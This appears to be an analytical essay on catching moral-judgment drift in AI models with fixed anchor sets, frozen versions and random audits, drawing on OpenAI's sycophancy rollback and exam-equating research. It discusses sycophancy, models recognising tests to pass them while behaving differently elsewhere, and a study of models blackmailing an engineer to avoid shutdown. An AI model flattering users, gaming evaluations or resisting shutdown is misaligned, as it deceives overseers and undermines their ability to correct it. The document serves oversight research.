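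Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on areas such as mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. A small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also appeared to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and the company was researching related problems. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

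The A/B test was a weak check on flattery because OpenAI judged such tests partly by users' thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped train the model. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. A self-revising model has a similar problem when the critic that selects its training verdicts also decides whether the new version is better.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. The change was easier to notice because it arrived in a single update and affected ordinary conversations. Far fewer users would complain about a slow change in verdicts about deceptive doctors, and those who liked the more lenient verdicts might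 not complain at all.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The tests should make sycophancy easier to catch, and the promise gives testers a way to stop a release over faults that nobody can yet measure.

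## How fixed sets of human-judged cases detect drift, and where they fail

OpenAI's new sycophancy tests check for a fault that users had already found. Developers can also use an anchor set, the fixed collection of human-judged cases, to look for changes that nobody has complained about yet. Because people choose the cases in advance, the model's confidence doesn't affect which verdicts get checked.

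### Building and running the set

Developers start by listing domains where people broadly agree, such as deceiving patients, cheating in exams or stealing from an employer, and collect several cases for each. A panel judges the cases without seeing the model's verdicts and writes down its reasons. If nine out of ten members agree, the case can serve as an anchor for a settled domain. A case that splits the panel six to four is also worth keeping, because a model that later becomes certain about it may have drifted from human judgment too.

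The cases must stay out of everything the model learns from, including any precedents that one version passes to the next. Developers run the whole set on every version, compare the results with the recorded human judgments as well as the last version's results, and send mismatches to people.

Suppose the panel graded the doctor's lie about the scan at 6.0, and a person reviews any anchor that the model grades more than one point away from the record. If the model's grade falls by 0.2 points per version, the case reaches a reviewer at version 6, when the model grades it 4.8. The same one-point threshold never flagged the case when applied to consecutive versions. If the panel condemned the lie because the patient had asked directly and needed the answer to plan the coming months, the reviewer can then check whether version 6's explanation counters that reason or no longer includes it.

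The wording of an anchor also has to stay fixed, because a developer who edits it, even just to tidy it up, loses its human verdict. Huang took the dilemmas for the study of yes-no bias from earlier research that had recorded how often people chose each option. Every trial carried a hash, a short code computed from the story's text that changes if any of the text does. The hashes confirmed that 19 of the 20 stories matched the originals. Huang had rewritten the other one so that its main character had to act instead of letting something happen by default, and therefore stopped comparing it with the human figures.

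Modest edits to a case can change the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited forum dilemmas to make the narrator look worse, 10% to 12% of verdicts flipped, and edits in the narrator's favour flipped 9% to 11%. Some anchors could include such pressure on purpose. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues scored validity separately from consistency, and based validity partly on whether a model's judgment withstood the user's own premises. An anchor in which the doctor argues eloquently for the lie would also test this, provided the panel had judged that text.

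### Frozen versions and random audits

Developers can also check cases that the triggers don't flag, either by keeping version 0 and running it beside each new version or by asking people to judge cases drawn at random.

| | Anchor set | Frozen first version | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human verdicts | Once, plus reviews of mismatches | None | Every round |
| Cases it can cover | Only those in the set | Any case | Any case |
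| What it compares the model with | Recorded human judgment | The model's own earlier judgment | Current human judgment |
| Mistakes present from the start | Visible if an anchor covers them | Invisible | Visible if the draw includes them |

Comparing a frozen version's verdicts with the current model's on all 50,000 cases in the earlier examples shows every verdict that has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement or a corruption. A frozen version can also supply training labels. Shafayat and colleagues used the starting model's majority answers to all the training problems as fixed labels. Training was much more stable than when the evolving model kept updating the labels, and performance was about as good. A moral model trained this way would be less likely to drift gradually, but it would inherit version 0's mistakes along with its good judgments.

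A random audit can include cases that nobody thought to put in an anchor set, but it needs new human verdicts each time. If ten people judge each of 300 anchors, the set takes 3,000 verdicts. That is six versions' worth of work if reviewers can give 500 verdicts per version, but most of it is done only once.

Another drawback of fresh verdicts is that people's standards can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. From May 2023 to August 2024, voters judged both answers bad in an average of 17% of votes, and that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded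 vote.

These people were rating chat answers while AI was improving fast, and their moral standards may well change more slowly. But if auditors did become stricter, an unchanged moral model would seem to get worse. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in strictness from other unchanged models and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Auditors could do something similar by re-judging a few old anchors mixed in among the new cases. If their verdicts on the anchors have shifted too, at least part of the apparent change in the model comes from the auditors. Asking which of two acts is worse might also give steadier results than asking for a grade, since in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

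### How many anchors are enough

Suppose 1% of a model's verdicts have flipped, and developers have drawn 300 anchors at random from the same pool of cases. The probability that at least one anchor has flipped is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

In the earlier example, 1% of verdicts flip at each version, so an alarm set at 2% never goes off. Among the 300 anchors, about three verdicts would have changed after one version and up to 60 after twenty, or about 50 if the flips are random.

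This calculation requires 300 separate cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* asks each question in six wordings but counts the six answers as one piece of evidence, because they tend to move together. If a developer writes 50 stories in six wordings each, the 300 texts may be worth little more than 50 anchors, and 50 anchors would include a flipped verdict only about 40% of the time.

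A random draw works poorly for narrow domains. If 50 of the 50,000 cases concern doctors who deceive patients, 300 random anchors have only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Developers can instead choose ten anchors from each of 30 domains. If half the verdicts in a domain have flipped, ten anchors have a 99.9% chance of including at least one flip. If a tenth have flipped, that chance falls to 65%, and raising it to 95% takes 29 anchors per domain, or 870 in total. This method over-represents small domains, so developers have to apply importance weights before they estimate the overall share of changed verdicts.

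Evaluators also need to count results separately for each domain. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic and one measure of quality. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the drop, while one that tracked them separately did with the same budget. *A Calibrated Instrument* similarly found, in a preliminary run on seven traits, that the overall score stayed flat although two traits had clearly shifted.

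A small set can be enough when a model fails everywhere at once. The self-training run on 17,398 mathematics problems ended in collapse, but Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of the problems with known answers was enough to find a good stopping point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set they tried, so almost any labelled problems would have revealed it. A model that had gone wrong about only one moral domain would not show such a broad decline.

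### Telling drift from noise

Some mismatches will be noise. If answers change at random 2.8% of the time, as in the earlier examples, 300 anchors could produce about eight random mismatches, nearly three times as many as one version's drift would. The 95% figure is therefore only the chance that the set contains a real flip, which developers still have to distinguish from the noise.

The remedy that takes the least work is to run each mismatched anchor ten more times and send people only those that mismatch in most of the runs. With eleven mismatches, that takes 110 extra runs, very few compared with the 50,000 cases the version judges anyway.

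Developers also need to know how noisy their own setup is. *A Calibrated Instrument* measures this noise with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. On questions about self-interest, the samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and readings of an unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. With thirty questions, the smallest fall the method could reliably detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points in models with more varied answers. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Settled domains therefore suit anchors, because answers there should vary least.

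Running the same test at every version raises the chance of a false alarm. With 2.8% noise, an alarm set at 14 mismatches would go off by mistake at about 4.5% of versions, so the chance of at least one false alarm over twenty versions is about 60%. Li found the same problem in software that uses anchors to monitor an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answers. A conventional test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

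Li's remedy is a monitor that starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and uses each new result to bet, at fair odds, that the gap between the AI judge and the human labels has changed. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. The monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 60 runs. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and in all 60 with 200. The larger set also ran four times as often, so the comparison doesn't show how much the number of anchors alone mattered.

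The developer of a moral model could also raise the alarm threshold to 17 mismatches, which cuts the chance of a false alarm over twenty versions to about 10%. If 1% of verdicts flip at each version, the alarm would still almost certainly go off by version 4, when about 12 anchors have changed. This works because every version is compared with the same fixed record, so changes add up from one version to the next.

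A small change that happens once and stays is harder to catch. Suppose three anchors flip at version 1 and nothing changes after that. An alarm at 17 would take about 24 versions on average to go off. A cumulative sum, the kind of chart used earlier for sliding grades, is faster. Write $m_t$ for the number of mismatches at version $t$ and $S_t$ for the running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - 9.9).$$

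The 9.9 is the 8.4 mismatches expected from chance plus an allowance of 1.5, which is again half the shift the check is meant to catch. After the three anchors flip, the total grows by about 1.5 per version and passes a limit of 12 after about eight versions. Noise alone would push the total past that limit only about once in 250 versions.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used such charts to monitor births at a hospital in Bristol. From 2001 to 2004, 0.44% of the babies they studied had a low score on the Apgar test, a quick check of a newborn's condition. They went through the 2005 births in order, with one chart for first-time mothers and another for the rest. On the first chart, each low score added about 0.40 to the total, each normal score subtracted about 0.003, and a total of 1 counted as a signal. Both charts signalled twice.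 The rate for the year was 0.67%, or 27 babies, compared with about 17 expected at the old rate.

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. With a limit of 1, the chart for first-time mothers would take about 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score, and it would raise a false alarm about once in 1,730 births. With a limit of 1.5, those numbers become 1,300 and 4,420.

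Sibanda and Sibanda caution that a signal does not prove that care has got worse, and they advise checking the data first. Their own results support this caution. They analysed the births after the fact, so nobody acted on the signals, yet the rate in both groups fell below its old level after the last signal. When an anchor alarm goes off, developers should likewise first check that the text, the instructions and the server have not changed.

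### What exam designers have learned

Education researchers have reused test questions for decades to measure change. In 1986, reading scores appeared to fall steeply in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks how well American pupils do at school. An investigation traced the drop mainly to differences in how the 1986 test presented questions reused from 1984 (Education Week, 1990). The investigators concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also advised against using a new question to track long-term trends until it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

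Both lessons apply to anchors. Developers should present them with the same instructions and settings each time, and in the same order if the model sees several together. If the procedure has to change, developers can test one model version under both the old and new procedures to measure the difference. They should also run new anchors alongside the old ones for at least two model versions before replacing any.

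Exam designers also repeat some questions from one exam to the next, to find out whether the new candidates are stronger or the new exam is easier. These repeated questions can themselves become easier or harder. *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift* (Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil, 2026) lists curriculum changes, exposure of the questions and cultural change among the causes.

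Discarding too many of the questions that shift can increase error. Steedle (2022), in *Finding Stability*, compared five methods of finding such questions in the ACT, an American college entrance exam. Steedle matched exam papers with themselves using data from two different dates, so a perfect method would have mapped every score to itself. The method that discarded the most questions, often 30% to 40% of the common ones, had the largest overall error on all three papers, while the two that discarded the fewest did best.

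When one question shared between versions of an exam changes in difficulty and the other shared questions do not, that question is probably a faulty measure. In a revision loop, however, an anchor that shifts alone may be the first sign of drift in a narrow domain. A developer who drops every anchor the model fails will end up with a set the model always passes. Even in education, the cause of a shift can be hard to establish. Sukin (2010), in *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, notes that a question may have become easier because teaching improved, in which case the change is real.

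Missing answers can bias a comparison more than changes in question difficulty. Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil simulated exams that shared eight questions. Making one or two of those questions harder caused little bias in the link between the exams, but the link became clearly biased when weaker candidates skipped more questions, and the error grew further when both happened. A model skips a question when it refuses to answer. If a new version starts refusing cases about medical deception and developers exclude those refusals, its agreement with people may look better than it is, so developers should count refusals separately.

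### Domains that nobody thought to include

An anchor set can have gaps, as OpenAI's release tests did. No list of domains is complete, because a model that answers millions of people will be asked about subjects its developers never considered.

Comparing each version with the frozen one helps fill these gaps. Suppose version 10 disagrees with version 0 on 40 of the 200 cases about keeping secrets, and no anchor covers that subject. People can judge some of those cases and add them to the set. Developers who have stored every version can then test each one on the new anchors to find when the change began.

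This comparison can't reveal a domain in which the model was wrong from the start. If the anchor set doesn't cover that domain, only a random audit is likely to find the mistakes, and that may take a long time. If the mistakes make up 0.1% of the confident cases and people review 100 of those cases per version, they have about an 86% chance of seeing at least one mistake within twenty versions. Even then, they may take it for an isolated slip.

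Ten anchors per domain would also show little if a model became slightly more lenient towards kind motives in every domain. If developers label every anchor with features such as the motive, the victim and the relationship, they can regroup the results by feature and see that most of the changed verdicts involve kind motives.

### Training towards the test

Anchors are hard to keep out of training for long. Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, list security breaches and practice among the ways exam questions become compromised. In a revision loop, corrections can also compromise anchors. When the model fails an anchor and a person corrects it, the correction may go into the training data, and the next version then passes the anchor because it has learned the answer. Developers therefore have to retire any anchor whose verdict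 they use for training.

Training on cases that merely resemble the test can cause the same problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%.

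Training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training it partly on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than several later models.

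Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training the model on conversations in which users faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations looked quite unlike the test, yet they improved the test result just as much with one twenty-eighth of the data, and they produced the best overall score on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

If a model fails the anchors about deceiving patients, training it on fifty more stories about deceived patients could raise its score while leaving its underlying judgment much the same. Training on the panel's reasons, or on different cases that involve the same principle, seems more promising. Developers can then test the model on anchors that differ in form from the training cases.

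Anchors also become less useful when developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose twenty candidate versions all agree with people on 95% of cases. On 300 anchors, luck alone would give the best of them a score of about 97%. If developers release the highest-scoring version each time, they will overestimate its agreement with people and may gradually favour versions that happen to do well on these anchors. One solution is to use 200 anchors for everyday checks and reserve the other 100 for occasional ones. The reserve is less sensitive, since if 1% of verdicts have changed, 100 anchors have only a 63% chance of including a changed one.

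### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might give its developers' preferred verdicts on the anchors and different ones elsewhere. Training on test-like questions could produce this pattern even if the model has no intent to deceive. The earlier audits of hiring, lending and medical triage suggest that models can often recognize an obvious test.

If recognition affects every version equally, it hides part of the model's behaviour but doesn't create false drift. It is more dangerous if later versions get better at recognising anchors, because their verdicts on anchors can then stay steady while their ordinary verdicts move. *A Calibrated Instrument* checked for a related effect by having two AI judges rate how much each question looked like a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, although the study could not rule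 out that recognition had some effect.

Anchor cases are easier to disguise in a revision loop than in most settings, because the model's normal work is judging short moral cases. Developers can draw anchors from the same sources as other cases and mix them in. They can also compare anchor results with random audits of ordinary cases. If agreement with people stays at 95% on the anchors but falls to 85% in the audits, something is wrong. The model may be recognizing the anchors, but it's also possible that the anchors don't cover some kinds of cases or that the auditors' standards have changed.

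### When the human record is wrong

The most serious objection to anchors is that they can preserve the moral mistakes of the people who judged them. In the 1950s many American doctors routinely withheld cancer diagnoses, and a panel of the time might well have approved of the lie about the scan. Anchors based on that panel's verdicts would have made a more honest model look corrupted. Today's panels presumably have blind spots too, and a model that must always match their verdicts can never help people see what they have missed.

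Exam designers face a milder form of this problem. Zwick (1992) describes a basic dilemma of the National Assessment, which has to measure change while keeping up with advances in the curriculum. Progress can't be measured with a test that changes freely, but a fixed test eventually measures outdated knowledge.

A failed anchor should therefore prompt a review, not an automatic reversal. Suppose the panel originally condemned the doctor who withheld a grim survival statistic because the patient had asked not to hear it, and version 8 calls this permissible because patients may decide what they want to know. If reviewers find that argument convincing, they change the record. If they reject it, developers correct the model. If they cannot agree, they record the case as a controversy, and it no longer belongs to a settled domain.

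The reviews are feasible. If 60 anchors fail over twenty versions and ten people review each one, they give 600 verdicts, or 30 of the 500 budgeted for each version. The real share would be higher, because discussing reasons takes longer than giving a quick verdict. Delay may be a bigger problem than the workload. While a panel deliberates, developers must choose which verdict the model uses. Keeping the old one is cautious, but if the new one is right, people keep getting worse advice until the review ends.

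Choosing the judges is harder, because neither the model nor its sister models can settle whether a change was good. Developers shouldn't decide alone either, because they want the new version to pass. A panel on medical deception could include patients as well as doctors, but no statistical method can determine how many of each to invite or what to do when the two groups disagree. Anyone who thinks the original panel was unrepresentative will object to its reviews for the same reason.

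Reviewers also need some protection from the model's skill in argument. They could judge the case before reading the model's reasons and again afterwards. If most of them change their verdicts, the reasons may be good or merely persuasive, so a second group could examine them alongside the best objections people can find.

People's verdicts can change without any argument. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes how researchers adjusted an AI evaluator to match people's ratings of research ideas. In the next round, people rated the new AI-generated ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But they also rated an unchanged idea written by a person 0.44 points higher than before, and the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for the general rise in ratings.

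The human record can drift too if panels approve one small change after another. Each approval may seem reasonable, but after twenty versions the record could match the model only because it was revised along with it. Developers should therefore keep every original verdict, with its date and reasons, and add later verdicts beside it. They can also periodically ask people who have never read the model's arguments to judge a sample of the revised anchors. If these people reject many of the approved changes, the earlier panels may have drifted with the model.
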